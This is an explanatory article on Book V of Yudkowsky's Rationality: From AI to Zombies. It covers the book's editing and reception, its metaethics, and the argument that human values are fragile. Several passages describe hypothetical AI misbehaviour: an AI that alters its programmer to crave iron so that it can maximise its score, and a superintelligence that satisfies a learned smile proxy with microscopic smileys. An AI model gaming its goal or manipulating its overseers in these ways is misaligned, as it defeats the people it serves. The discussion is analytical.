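# Mere Goodness: Book V of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Rationality: From AI to Zombies

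## What the book is, how it was assembled and how its first readers took it

*Mere Goodness* is the fifth of the six books in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook of about 1,800 pages. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released the ebook in March 2015. *Mere Goodness* contains 35 essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. All began as blog posts, and they are about human values, meaning what people want, whether a short principle or a computer program could capture it, and how a person should act on it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI reorganized the posts and wrote the introductions.

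### From a daily blog to an ebook

By 2007 Yudkowsky had spent years considering what goals a future AI should have. In 2001 he wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a technical document on how to design an AI with benevolent goals. "Friendly AI" is his name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity.

Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with him and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors, according to the EA Forum. From August 2007 to May 2009 he posted every day. In a short account on his website, also titled *Overcoming Bias*, he describes the daily deadline as an experiment in writing faster and puts the blog's traffic at around a quarter of a million page views a month. In March 2009 he founded the community blog Less Wrong and moved his old posts there. He had grouped about half of them into thematic series, and readers came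 to call all of them the Sequences.

In *Rifts in Rationality*, a review of the ebook, the economist James Miller explains why Yudkowsky's campaign for safe AI led him to write about errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky believed that the world faced a serious threat that people were not yet rational enough to see, so he set out to improve the thinking of a small group of potential supporters.

The essays on value bear on AI more directly, since whoever builds a powerful AI has to give it a goal. Decision theorists describe an agent's aims with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a safe action certainly leads to an outcome worth 5, and a risky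 one has equal chances of leading to outcomes worth 12 and 0. The risky action has an expected utility of 6, so the agent takes it. The numbers can track anything, including other people's welfare, so the agent need not be selfish.

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. A woman who takes a bus to visit a sick friend wants the bus ride only as a means, but she wants her friend's recovery for itself. In *Ends*, his introduction to Book V, Bensinger writes that humans care about the consequences of their actions, but not consistently enough to count as agents with utility functions. So nobody can simply copy a person's utility function into a machine, and much of the book is about what goes wrong when someone writes down a guess instead.

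### The three parts and their order

For the ebook, Bensinger added 58 posts that had never belonged to a named series and removed 105 others, as he reported in his *Announcement* (2015). That left 333 posts in 26 sequences, lettered A to Z. He wrote in the release post, *Rationality*, that he had timed the release for the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, which had already brought many readers to the same ideas. Book V contains sequences U, V and W. It fills about 200 pages, counting Bensinger's introduction and a closing interlude, "The Twelve Virtues of Rationality".

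| Part | Question | Main essays, with the dates of the original posts |
|---|---|---|
| U. Fake Preferences (7 essays) | Why have attempts to state human values failed? | "Fake Selfishness" and "Fake Morality" (November 2007), "Fake Utility Functions" (December 2007), "The Design Space of Minds-in-General" (June 2008) |
| V. Value Theory (17 essays) | What stands in the way of a better theory, and what should it include? | "No Universally Compelling Arguments" (June 2008), "Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps" and "Magical Categories" (August 2008), "Value is Fragile" (January 2009) |
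| W. Quantified Humanism (11 essays) | When should a person calculate, and when trust a moral feeling or a rule? | "The Allais Paradox" and "The 'Intuitions' Behind 'Utilitarianism'" (January 2008), "When (Not) to Use Probabilities" (July 2008), "Ethical Injunctions" (October 2008) |

Bensinger arranged the essays, and his order is not chronological. Part V ends with "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow", from July 2008, placed directly after "Value is Fragile", which Yudkowsky wrote six months later. Six of the eleven essays in Part W, including "The Allais Paradox" and "Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality", come from thirteen days in January 2008. Most of Part V comes from Yudkowsky's series on metaethics (the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true), which he began on 20 June 2008, according to the dates in LessWrong's *Metaethics sequence*. Readers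 who followed the blog therefore met most of the advice on moral decisions before the theory of morality, while the ebook puts the theory first.

Parts U and W had no counterpart among the old series, but Part V is a heavily cut version of the metaethics series. LessWrong's *Original Sequences*, which preserves the older lists, has 38 posts under metaethics, and Bensinger kept 11 of them in Part V. He cut "Is Morality Preference?", "Is Morality Given?", "Moral Error and Moral Disagreement" and, most surprisingly, "The Meaning of Right", in which Yudkowsky set out his own account of what "right" means. He kept "Morality as Fixed Computation", which Yudkowsky wrote ten days later to clarify that account. According to LessWrong's page on metaethics, Yudkowsky worried that the series had failed to get its central point across, which may be part of the reason for the cuts.

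The book cuts more heavily from fun theory, Yudkowsky's name for the study of what a future worth living in would contain. It keeps 3 of the 26 posts: "High Challenge", "Serious Stories" and "Sympathetic Minds". The omitted posts include "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", "Complex Novelty", "Eutopia is Scary" and the short story "Failed Utopia #4-2". Bensinger nonetheless spends a good part of his introduction on fun theory and calls it one of the more neglected applications of value theory. Part W takes two of the eight posts on ethical injunctions, which are rules that a person keeps even when their own reasoning favours breaking them. The remaining three essays of Part V, "Magical Categories", "The True Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Value is Fragile", were not on the old lists of metaethics and fun theory posts.

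Book V builds on the earlier books. Yudkowsky wrote some of the material on evolution in Book III, *The Machine in the Ghost*, to prepare readers for Part U. He had planned to post "Fake Utility Functions" on 1 November 2007 but found that it needed more than a month of preliminary posts. He admitted this in "Fake Fake Utility Functions", which itself ran so long that he put off the real post for another day. The posts he had written in the meantime included "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers", in which he argued that living things act on drives that helped their ancestors reproduce and do not aim at reproduction itself. If that is right, human wants are by-products of a process that had no goals, and there is little reason to expect them to reduce to one simple goal.

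Book IV, *Mere Reality*, presents reductionism, the view that minds, like everything else, are made of parts that are not themselves mental. In "No Universally Compelling Arguments", Yudkowsky uses this view to argue that no moral argument is guaranteed to persuade every possible mind, because a mind is a physical process and someone could in principle build one that responds to any given argument with any given conclusion. Book VI, *Becoming Stronger*, covers self-improvement and how groups can reason well together.

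### Bensinger's case for the last part

Of the three topics in Book V, Bensinger calls the application of theories to everyday moral judgment the most important. His view of value is broad, covering food, friendship and an evening at the cinema as well as morality. Attempts to sum it up have a poor record, which he describes as "piled high with the corpses of failed Guiding Principles". He reasons that people study their values in order to act on them better, so a theory that doesn't help them do this is useless, and one that gets in the way is worse than none. Sometimes an explicit theory is so weak that a vague first impulse is a safer guide, and sometimes a systematic approach works better. Bensinger offers no general rule for telling these cases apart, but he recommends collecting examples and learning the warning signs.

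This test is sensible but hard to run, because an observer needs a fair idea of what somebody's values are to judge whether a theory has helped fulfil them. Parts U and V leave that problem open. The order of writing also weakens the picture slightly. Yudkowsky wrote most of Part W before the essays on metaethics, so he can hardly have meant it as an application of them. The two parts may still fit together, but a reader has to check this essay by essay.

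### First readers

Yudkowsky was among the first to criticize the work, listing five mistakes in a preface dated February 2015. The largest, he says, was not realizing that the main problem in learning to think well is practising it. He also chose grand, abstract examples over problems from daily life, focused too much on belief and too little on action, organized the posts badly, and was rude about ideas he considered stupid. Bensinger's reordering improved the organization as far as it could without a rewrite. Yudkowsky concludes that the work as a whole still seems "better than nothing". Three of the five mistakes involve neglecting practice, and Book V is more open to that criticism than most of the ebook because so many of its examples involve alien minds and distant futures. Some admirers were less critical. In *The People of the Book* (2016), a blogger declared that there was nothing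 wrong with the Sequences and that Yudkowsky had anticipated basically every challenge to them.

The main complaint in the comments under the release post was that newcomers would not get through the book. One reader had wanted to buy copies for other people but decided against it. This reader thought that the preface and introductions seemed to address people who already knew the posts, that the opening example about drawing balls from an urn was dull, that technical terms went unexplained, and that the frequent use of religion as an example of error would put off most of the population. Bensinger agreed about the jargon and the weak opening, but said he had kept the urn because later essays return to it, two of them in Part V. He thought removing religion altogether would have meant writing an entirely new book, but agreed that the text could introduce such examples more gradually. He was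 considering an edit of the first two books that would let agnostic or culturally religious readers start with the second and get further before they met many of these examples. Another commenter found the text "a bit… neutered" because the editing had softened some of the cruder examples.

Early readers mentioned Book V mostly as a joke. Yudkowsky's parable "Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps" is about a people who care only about piling pebbles into heaps of the right size, which turns out to mean a prime number of pebbles. The ebook has a heap of stones on its cover. One reader jokingly protested that the cover was incorrect. Others counted nine or ten stones and agreed that either number was unacceptable, since neither is prime.

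Miller's review is the most favourable of the longer responses, though he disclosed that he had given money to MIRI and spoken at one of its events. He thought that much of the material could improve people's thinking in general, which he doubted that schools do beyond the basics, and he recommended the ebook to anyone interested in effective charity. He also noted that many of the insights come from economics, psychology and decision theory rather than from Yudkowsky, and that the explanation of Occam's razor had not helped him understand it. He fairly reported the book's central claim about human values, which is that they are an accident of evolution, so an artificial mind would arrive at the same value of π as people do but would have no particular reason to share their morals. He then raised an objection that a religious reader might make, that morality can be derived by reason and a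 sufficiently intelligent machine would therefore discover it. He did not pursue the objection, though much of Part V is Yudkowsky's attempt to answer it.

Kevin Lacker's *Book Review of 'Rationality'* covers Books III to VI and repeatedly half-agrees with them. Lacker lists quantum mechanics, evolutionary psychology and Yudkowsky's own life as the ebook's areas of application, but not human values. He disputes Yudkowsky's faith in Bayesian reasoning, the practice of adjusting probabilities by a fixed mathematical rule as evidence comes in. If "rational" just means using whatever strategy works best, Lacker argues, then any principle added to the definition will sometimes be worth ignoring, including Bayes's rule. Mental effort is also limited, so a quick decision that is 80% right can beat a slow one that is 90% right. He also defends gut feeling in moral choices, which bears on Part W.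 Evidence that people who adopt the philosophy do better at some practical endeavour would change his mind, but he had seen none yet. This test is close to the standard Bensinger sets for a theory of value, and it relates to the failing Yudkowsky puts first in his preface. The only piece of Book V that Lacker recommends is the interlude on the twelve virtues, for people who do not want to read 1,800 pages.

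The Less Wrong reading group reached Book V in early 2016 and spent two weeks on each part. Few people took part. The handful of comments on the *Rationality Reading Group* thread for Part U were about the summaries of the essays, not the essays themselves. On the Part V thread, someone remarked that the group seemed "not very active", and then there was one long and rather good exchange. A participant defended the study of simple moral theories against the view that only a theory as messy as human beings can make progress. Another replied that values formed by millions of years of evolutionary accident are very unlikely to fit a simple model, and cited "Value is Fragile". A third pointed to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. That rule is short because it takes human beings as its input and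 leaves the details to them. The reply was that a formula like "what humans value is valuable" is simple only because it doesn't describe what humans value.

A poll on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, attracted few votes in the thread on Part W. The reader who posted it doubted that rationality requires anyone to maximize expected utility, and gave the example of a man who sells his convertible on Monday for $5,000 and buys an SUV for $5,010. On Tuesday he trades the SUV for a motorcycle on the same terms, and on Wednesday the motorcycle for his old convertible. He ends up with the same car and $30 less, which decision theorists usually take as a sign of incoherent preferences. But he enjoyed driving something different each day, and $30 may be a fair price for that. Whether he has made a mistake depends on whether the driving counts as part of the outcome.

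Book V has never come out in the printed edition that Bensinger promised in 2015. MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality"* (2018) announced print versions of the first two volumes, revised for new readers and with a glossary, and said that the other four would follow over the coming months. About three years later, a commenter on Bensinger's post about the new edition asked about the remaining volumes, and the Less Wrong team answered maybe within a year, or "maybe, never". In September 2026 MIRI's series page still listed two printed books, with the rest due in the coming months. Book V therefore never received the revision that the first two volumes did. One reader, tired of waiting, typeset the entire ebook and ordered a single bound copy from a print-on-demand service for about $12.

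## Why no single principle sums up human values, and what "right" refers to

Part U opens with *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), which uses a conversation about a pill to argue against the view that everything people want comes down to happiness, their own or somebody else's. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take one. When Stock replied that they would be far more fun than doing the research, Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

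### What refusing the pill shows

Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but an effect of an action need not be the reason for it. A blogger who takes ibuprofen for a headache will feel less pain, but may have taken it mainly to finish the post. If all value reduces to happiness, no other result can ever count, so a single exception refutes the claim. Yudkowsky's exception involves a pill that gives at least as much joy as research does, without the discovery. Anyone who wanted discoveries purely for the joy would take it.

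Yudkowsky thinks full value needs both a real achievement and a person who takes pleasure in it. He sees no value in a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a locked room where no one can see them. He would also refuse to live among simulated lovers without minds, even if a pill could make him forget that they were simulated. Robert Nozick made much the same distinction decades earlier. According to the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, he held that people distinguish between the experience of doing something and actually doing it, and want their happiness tied to real accomplishments.

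Refusing the pill can show that a person currently cares about more than how they will feel, though not that they are right to care or that everyone does. One commenter doubted that the pill would work, because the mind would look for its accomplishment and find nothing. A person who refuses for that reason is still choosing by expected happiness. Another commenter said that whatever ultimately motivates a person must be happiness by definition, but this makes the theory empty, because it no longer predicts who will take the pill.

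A few people are consistent hedonists. In the discussion under *[SEQ RERUN] Fake Utility Functions*, a reader who values happiness alone accepted that maximizing it would end life as we know it. The remaining beings might not even be intelligent, but they would be very happy, and the reader considered that good enough. This reader would presumably take the pill, so the pill is no argument against their view.

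### Principles that do not decide anything

Most people who profess a single principle are less consistent. In *Fake Selfishness*, Yudkowsky describes a man who claimed to be purely selfish and urged him to be selfish too. Yudkowsky asked why he wanted that, since an altruist is easier to exploit. The man answered that selfish people see the point of productive work and do not pass laws against other people's property. But Yudkowsky already opposed such laws, and he had chosen a job he expected to benefit many people, including this man, over one that paid more. So he asked which had come first, the commitment to selfishness or the wish to convert others to it. The man conceded that the wish might have come first.

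*Fake Morality* applies similar reasoning to the claim that only fear of God keeps people from murder. If a powerful being threatened to kill you for entering a bathroom between 7 and 10 in the morning, you would be relieved when it withdrew the threat. A believer who is horrified at the thought of God no longer punishing murder must therefore already object to murder for some other reason. Believers do not similarly ask what would stop people from eating pork if God no longer punished it.

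A religious philosopher objected in the comments on *Fake Morality* that losing faith might change a person's moral views rather than remove them. He expected that as an atheist he would still think murder wrong, but would care much less about respect for the sacred and would probably reject traditional sexual morality. Yudkowsky could answer that a believer who dreads this change evidently cares about the sacred now. But the believer might stop caring once the faith is gone, so Yudkowsky's argument holds for opposition to murder but is much weaker for values that depend on doctrine.

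The same pattern worried Yudkowsky most in people who wanted to give a powerful AI one simple goal. *Fake Utility Functions* takes the example of someone who proposes "complexity". Asked whether mothers would still love their children, this person replies that the parent-child relationship is complex, so the AI would encourage it. Yudkowsky points out that an AI searching for complexity would look for something more complex than that relationship. Also, somebody who valued only complexity would have to say that a mother's love is good just because it is complex, and would lose interest if it became simpler. Someone who defends complexity by its good effect on mothers shows that they value the love itself. Yudkowsky calls the principle a fake utility function because the person credits it for conclusions while using their other values to choose which applications to mention.

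Yudkowsky later described a real proposal of this kind. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested at a conference that an AI should seek to compress data about its environment, since science and art both do this. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that a machine could score far better by encrypting long streams of ones and zeros and then revealing the key to itself. Schmidhuber had thought of science and art because he already liked them.

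Yudkowsky argues instead that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that reproduces them would be long. Evolution gave people many separate drives. A mother, for example, does not derive her love for her daughter from a more basic aim. He concludes that people should no more expect to compress morality into a simple rule than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits.

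This is a strong case against trusting a principle just because its admirers endorse it. It does not prove that every such principle is false, because people can apply a correct rule dishonestly. Yudkowsky himself says that his point about mothers is descriptive. A utilitarian can agree that people want many different things and still hold that only happiness makes an action right. To answer the utilitarian, Yudkowsky needs to explain what "right" means.

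### Minds that no argument can move

Yudkowsky starts from the range of possible minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, he writes that all humans share one brain architecture and so occupy a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, while two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. About two to the trillionth power possible minds can be described in a trillion bits or fewer, so any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

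The number of possible minds proves little by itself. All of those minds fit into a trillion bits, for instance, and that stays true however many there are. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* gives a better reason. If a transistor in one machine outputs +3 volts whenever the machine accepts a certain moral argument, an engineer could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little gray man climbs out at that moment and switches the output to −3 volts. Nothing in physics rules out the second machine, so the argument does not persuade every possible mind. Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a reasonable ghost inside the machine that would look over the machine's code and overrule it.

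One critic on LessWrong complained that "compelling" has two meanings. If it means "persuasive", then the conclusion is true but trivial, since no philosopher of note thought that a moral argument would persuade every listener. Followers of Kant use it to mean that every rational being is committed to the moral law whether or not it accepts this, much as a person who believes the premises of a proof is committed to its conclusion. The gray man example doesn't refute them, because they can call his machine irrational. Yudkowsky's argument does succeed against his main opponents, who expected any sufficiently intelligent AI to discover morality and obey it. An unexplained commitment that doesn't change the machine's behaviour would not make it safe.

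If there is no neutral judge to persuade, justification has to start from somewhere. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* first makes this point about ordinary beliefs. Someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the urn's maker picked the chance of red at random between 0 and 1, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. The draws alone do not settle which assumption to use. There could even be creatures who expect the future to be unlike the past, and who defend this rule on the grounds that it has always failed before.

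Yudkowsky answers that we should keep examining our assumptions with the minds we have, because we have no others. He denies that this is viciously circular. Writing on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams, provides no evidence about helium, whereas a brain shaped by natural selection has at least a plausible history of tracking the world. But the backward creatures also approve of their own rule when they apply it to itself, and he admits in *My Kind of Reflection* that he has not worked out exactly how a good loop differs from a vicious circle.

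The appeal to evolution is also weaker for morality. Ancestors who misjudged where a lion was tended to die, so selection favoured accurate beliefs about lions. But it favoured love of one's children because that left more descendants, whether or not such love is right. A reader of *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, another of the 2008 posts, noted that he could check the product of 19 and 103 by laying out pebbles in rows and counting them, but could check a moral conclusion only against his own moral sense, whose reliability was in question.

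### The pebble-sorters

*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* describes people who cannot say why some heaps are correct, because they have never noticed that the correct ones have a prime number of pebbles. An early leader built a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and his followers copied it. Over the centuries, educated sorters came to feel that 91 was wrong (it is 7 times 13) and scattered those heaps, some of them great works of art. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19 (103 times 19 is 1,957).

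Cynical sorters, the Heap Relativists, conclude that opinion about heaps only changes with fashion. They are wrong, since 91 was never prime. But they are the only ones who worry that an AI might build heaps of 8. Everybody else assumes that a superior mind would immediately see that 8 is incorrect. It would certainly see that 8 is not prime, but whether it would care depends on how the sorters built it.

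*2-Place and 1-Place Words* helps explain what "correct" means here. A two-place word needs two inputs. For example, "correct according to" needs a judge and a heap. A one-place word such as "prime" needs only the heap. If the pebble-sorters are always the judge, "correct according to" becomes a test that also needs only a heap. Programmers call this currying. In the same way, fixing one input of "plus" at 2 gives a new function that adds 2 to any number.

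The test that results is primality, and its definition does not mention pebble-sorters. If they all woke up tomorrow wanting heaps of 8, they would have stopped caring about primes, and 8 would still not be prime. Yudkowsky thinks human moral words work the same way. It is a fact about people that they care about kindness and fairness, but the standard they apply when they call something right is about kindness and fairness, not human brains.

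### "Right" as a fixed question

The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether Yudkowsky's position was that "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky answers that it is not. He imagines an AI whose goal is for its programmer to get what he wants. The AI scores 20 points for 20 units of X if the programmer wants X weakly, and 60 points for 30 units of Y if he wants Y strongly. X is hard to obtain, while Y is stable and easy to obtain, such as iron atoms. The AI's best plan is to alter the programmer so that he strongly wants iron, and then make a great deal of it.

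People do not approve of that future, so their standard cannot be "whatever I end up wanting, I get". Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, an ordinary calculator works out the sum, 5. The other works out what it is itself about to display, so any answer it displays is correct. He thinks people resemble the ordinary one. When they wonder what is right, they are asking how to keep their friends from harm, how everyone can have more fun, and perhaps a thousand other things. They can change their minds, even about what counts as a good moral argument, but the changes come from that starting point.

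Nobody can write the whole question down, because people cannot read it off their own brains. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already proposed a way around this, in which the AI would work out people's better-informed wishes for itself, act where they agreed and hold back where they diverged. Yudkowsky added that the document had become obsolete in two days. Under his 2008 theory, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is best understood as a method of finding out what is right, not as the definition of it. If someone first altered humanity to crave iron, the method would give a different output, but what is right would stay the same.

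### Richard Chappell's objections

In 2011 the philosopher Richard Chappell restated the theory in a comment that many LessWrong readers found clearer than the original. He took "right" to be a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Water", for example, refers to H2O even when we are discussing a planet whose lakes hold something else, whereas "the tallest person in the world" refers to different people in different situations. On this reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", and it has that meaning because the speaker, on due reflection, values X, Y and Z. Murder would therefore still be wrong if I had a killer's desires, though I would then speak a slightly different language in which the sentence "murder is right" was true.

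Yudkowsky never quite accepted the label. He wrote in 2012 that several philosophers had suggested it but that he did not see it that way, since a person who attaches the word to another idea is only talking about something else. A commenter explained that rigidity concerns whether our own word keeps its reference when we imagine things otherwise, not how other people use the word. The example of the two calculators suggests that Yudkowsky wanted "right" to work this way.

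Chappell's main objection, made in 2008, is that if Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, but each is talking about their own standard, both statements can be true and the two don't disagree. Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that such disputes, along with moral error and moral progress, were the main reason for his theory. Bob can't directly see what his own standard implies, so he can be wrong about it, as the early pebble-sorters were when they built heaps of 91. And since Bob and Sally are both human, they are probably asking the same question, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

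This accounts for most everyday disputes, but only if Bob and Sally share a standard. Chappell thought that people can disagree about the most basic reasons for action and still mean the same thing by "right", which Yudkowsky's theory rules out. If speakers' deepest values fix what the word refers to, those values cannot be wrong, and Chappell found this infallibility implausible too. Another reader answered that people can be badly wrong about what their deepest values are. That allows for many errors, but not the kind Chappell meant, in which someone knows their fundamental values perfectly and the values themselves are mistaken.

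His last objection was that human preferences should not determine what "right" refers to. He held that morality consists of standards shared by all fully reasonable agents. One defender of Yudkowsky asked why alien baby-eaters in another universe should have a veto over human moral intuitions, and was content with arguments that work among humans.

### Relativism and the missing argument for convergence

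Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, had specialized in metaethics but still could not work out Yudkowsky's position. In the 2011 discussion, Yudkowsky told him that the nearest view in academic philosophy was moral functionalism, which Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed in the 1990s. They held that moral words refer to whatever ordinary properties fit the role those words have in people's moral thinking, once people have reflected on it. Yudkowsky's example was a pie that three equally hungry people had worked equally hard to get. It is a mathematical fact that giving each person a third divides the pie equally. People find facts of this kind compelling and call them "fairness".

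In the same discussion, someone asked whether anything besides Gary's preferences could justify what Gary should do. Yudkowsky answered with another hypothetical pill, one that would change Gary's preferences. Gary would refuse it, because taking it would not change what is right. So his preferences are about things like fairness, not about the preferences themselves. This is a good reply to the view that "right" means "what I prefer", but it does not explain why Gary's starting point deserves more respect than the pebble-sorters'. Yudkowsky would say that Gary's is better because it is kinder, and he is content to judge by the standard being examined.

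In *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, ChrisHallquist (2013) asked why so many readers had been confused. The most popular answer, from a commenter called Ishaan, was that the confusion was about words. Yudkowsky says that morality is not arbitrary and that no argument persuades every mind. Both can be true if "good" means roughly what humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would endorse. An AI that wants only paperclips can then agree that killing is bad and not care. Tyrrell McAllister corrected this definition by tying "good" to our CEV as it actually is, because otherwise different things would be good if our values were different.

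Rob Bensinger compared morality to a liking for ice cream. His preference for vanilla is a physical fact that he can't change at will, and no argument would persuade every possible mind to share it. He meant this to be reassuring, but many readers would take it as an admission that morality is subjective. ChrisHallquist argued in a follow-up post that no proof in mathematics or science convinces every possible mind either, and nobody calls arithmetic subjective for that reason. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks objectivity requires universal persuasion. But a mind can reject kindness without being wrong about anything it cares about, whereas rejecting arithmetic would give it wrong answers when it counted pebbles.

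The charge of relativism is partly fair. Yudkowsky is not a relativist if relativism means that "murder is wrong" becomes false when a murderer's desires change. Several critics understood this but still felt that he had moved the relativism from the sentence to the choice of language. He can say that the pebble-sorters are not good, but he offers no standard by which they are mistaken.

Muehlhauser's criticism in ChrisHallquist's thread goes deeper, because it concerns human beings. He agreed that something like moral realism (the view that some moral claims are objectively true) is possible in a purely physical world. But Yudkowsky also seemed to think it is true, which would require human values to converge strongly as people learned more and resolved their inner conflicts. Muehlhauser could find no argument for that convergence. The reply to Chappell about Bob and Sally depends on it,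 and so does much of the promise of CEV. If people's values would still differ after full reflection, then different people mean different things by "right".

Later work has not filled the gap. Forethought's 2025 paper *Convergence and Compromise* considers the hopeful evidence that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Much apparent moral disagreement is also about facts. For example, two people may differ over legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Forethought was not convinced by this evidence that people would come to share an accurate moral view and act on it.

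Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, has kept more possibilities open than Yudkowsky did. In 2014 he listed six metaethical positions that he found plausible, ranging from the view that there are moral facts that would motivate most intelligent beings to the view that there are no facts even about what is rational. More recently he wrote that Yudkowsky had been too confident in his metaethics. He also thinks it is a bad plan for anyone to solve such problems on a deadline and build the answers into an AI while most professional philosophers still reject them. Someone asked him what he would say to a person who considers academic philosophy too broken for its views to count. Yudkowsky's posts teach readers to be comfortable rejecting popular beliefs, but the questioner distinguished being confident that almost everyone is wrong from being confident that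 one has found the right answer.

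## Whether an AI could acquire human values, and what a small error would cost

Yudkowsky never set out his argument about AI in one place. *Value is Fragile* (2009) comes nearest, but he says there that the full case would take him back through 75% of his posts, so he gives only the conclusion. The rest is spread over Parts U and V. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Human value has many parts, and most of them do not follow from the others.
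2. A short label or a set of examples does not tell a machine what those parts are.
3. Other minds would not have parts such as sympathy or boredom by default.
4. A powerful agent whose goal leaves out even one crucial part would produce a future worth almost nothing.

If all four claims are true, well-meaning programmers could build an AI that follows its code exactly and still lose nearly everything they care about. Critics have mostly attacked the claim about examples and the claim about a single omission.

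### Challenge and pain

The example of the pill that simulates scientific discovery suggested that people want more than a feeling. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky adds that they also want more than results. He imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. Good games take effort, so someone writes a program to help players get past the hard parts. Making the games easy from the start would be simpler, and the simplest game would just display "YOU WIN".

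Few people would want to stare at that screen forever. Yudkowsky allows that sometimes only the result matters. If an alien offered a cure for cancer for thirty dollars, a researcher who had spent twenty years looking for one should buy it. But a race is worth running only if the other runners are real, the runner relies on their own skill and will, and somebody is conscious of it all. Any of these can be missing while the others remain, so a machine could learn about one without learning about the rest.

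*Serious Stories* supports the first premise less firmly. Yudkowsky asks whether a good future would contain pain, given that nearly all the greatest stories are tragedies and nobody wants to live in one. The philosopher David Pearce hopes to abolish suffering through biotechnology, and Yudkowsky thinks this is probably feasible. He leans towards keeping the bearable kinds of pain, partly because he fears that deleting large pieces of human nature would leave something as simple as a pleasure maximizer. But he ends undecided, and he never claims that every part of human life is indispensable. Pain may be a part that people could lose without losing everything else.

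### Labels, upbringing and smiling faces

*Detached Lever Fallacy* takes its name from a television story that Yudkowsky heard about at a science fiction convention. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialize and fly through asteroids. Their captain prises a lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialize too.

Yudkowsky thought AI programmers made the captain's mistake when they typed facts such as "apple is a fruit" into a database. The word "apple" works on human readers because their brains already contain machinery for recognizing, handling and tasting apples. The database has no such machinery, so the word is like a lever without the machine it was built to control.

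He makes the same objection to raising an AI in a loving family. Children respond to kindness because evolution equipped them to, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would keep that goal however lovingly it was raised. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold. Likewise, kindness that develops in response to good parents is harder to build than kindness that is always present.

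*Dreams of AI Design* explains why such plans seem plausible to the people who make them. People predict other minds largely by imagining themselves in the same state, so they don't notice how much work their own brains are doing. Aristotle thought the brain cools the blood and that people are calm and contemplative because their brains are large. A designer who believed him might try to make a computer contemplative by cooling it. Similarly, a programmer can't write a chess program from the instruction "make good moves" until somebody thinks of a search tree, in which the program works through possible moves and replies and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad.

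Both essays address programmers who write a mind by hand or describe it in words. Yudkowsky also objected to a proposal for machines that would learn from examples. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into much more intelligent ones as their basic emotions, so that human happiness would reward them. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

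In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this self-contradictory because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley from a human face, a distinction even simple neural networks could learn. He also thought Yudkowsky preferred drama to truth.

Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that a program can easily tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but that deciding which new pictures count as smiles is hard. Suppose the training examples are human smiles, labelled positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. Both "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit every label, but the second category also includes molecular smileys. The examples don't determine which category the machine learns, because none of them is a molecular smiley.

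The number of possible rules is enormous. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 such pictures. A rule sorts all of them into those that count and those that don't, so the number of rules is 2 raised to the number of pictures. Any realistic set of examples is consistent with a vast number of these rules. Which one the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalize in some ways and not others.

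Yudkowsky illustrates this with an old story, whose source he could not find, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the test photographs perfectly and then failed in the field. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks.

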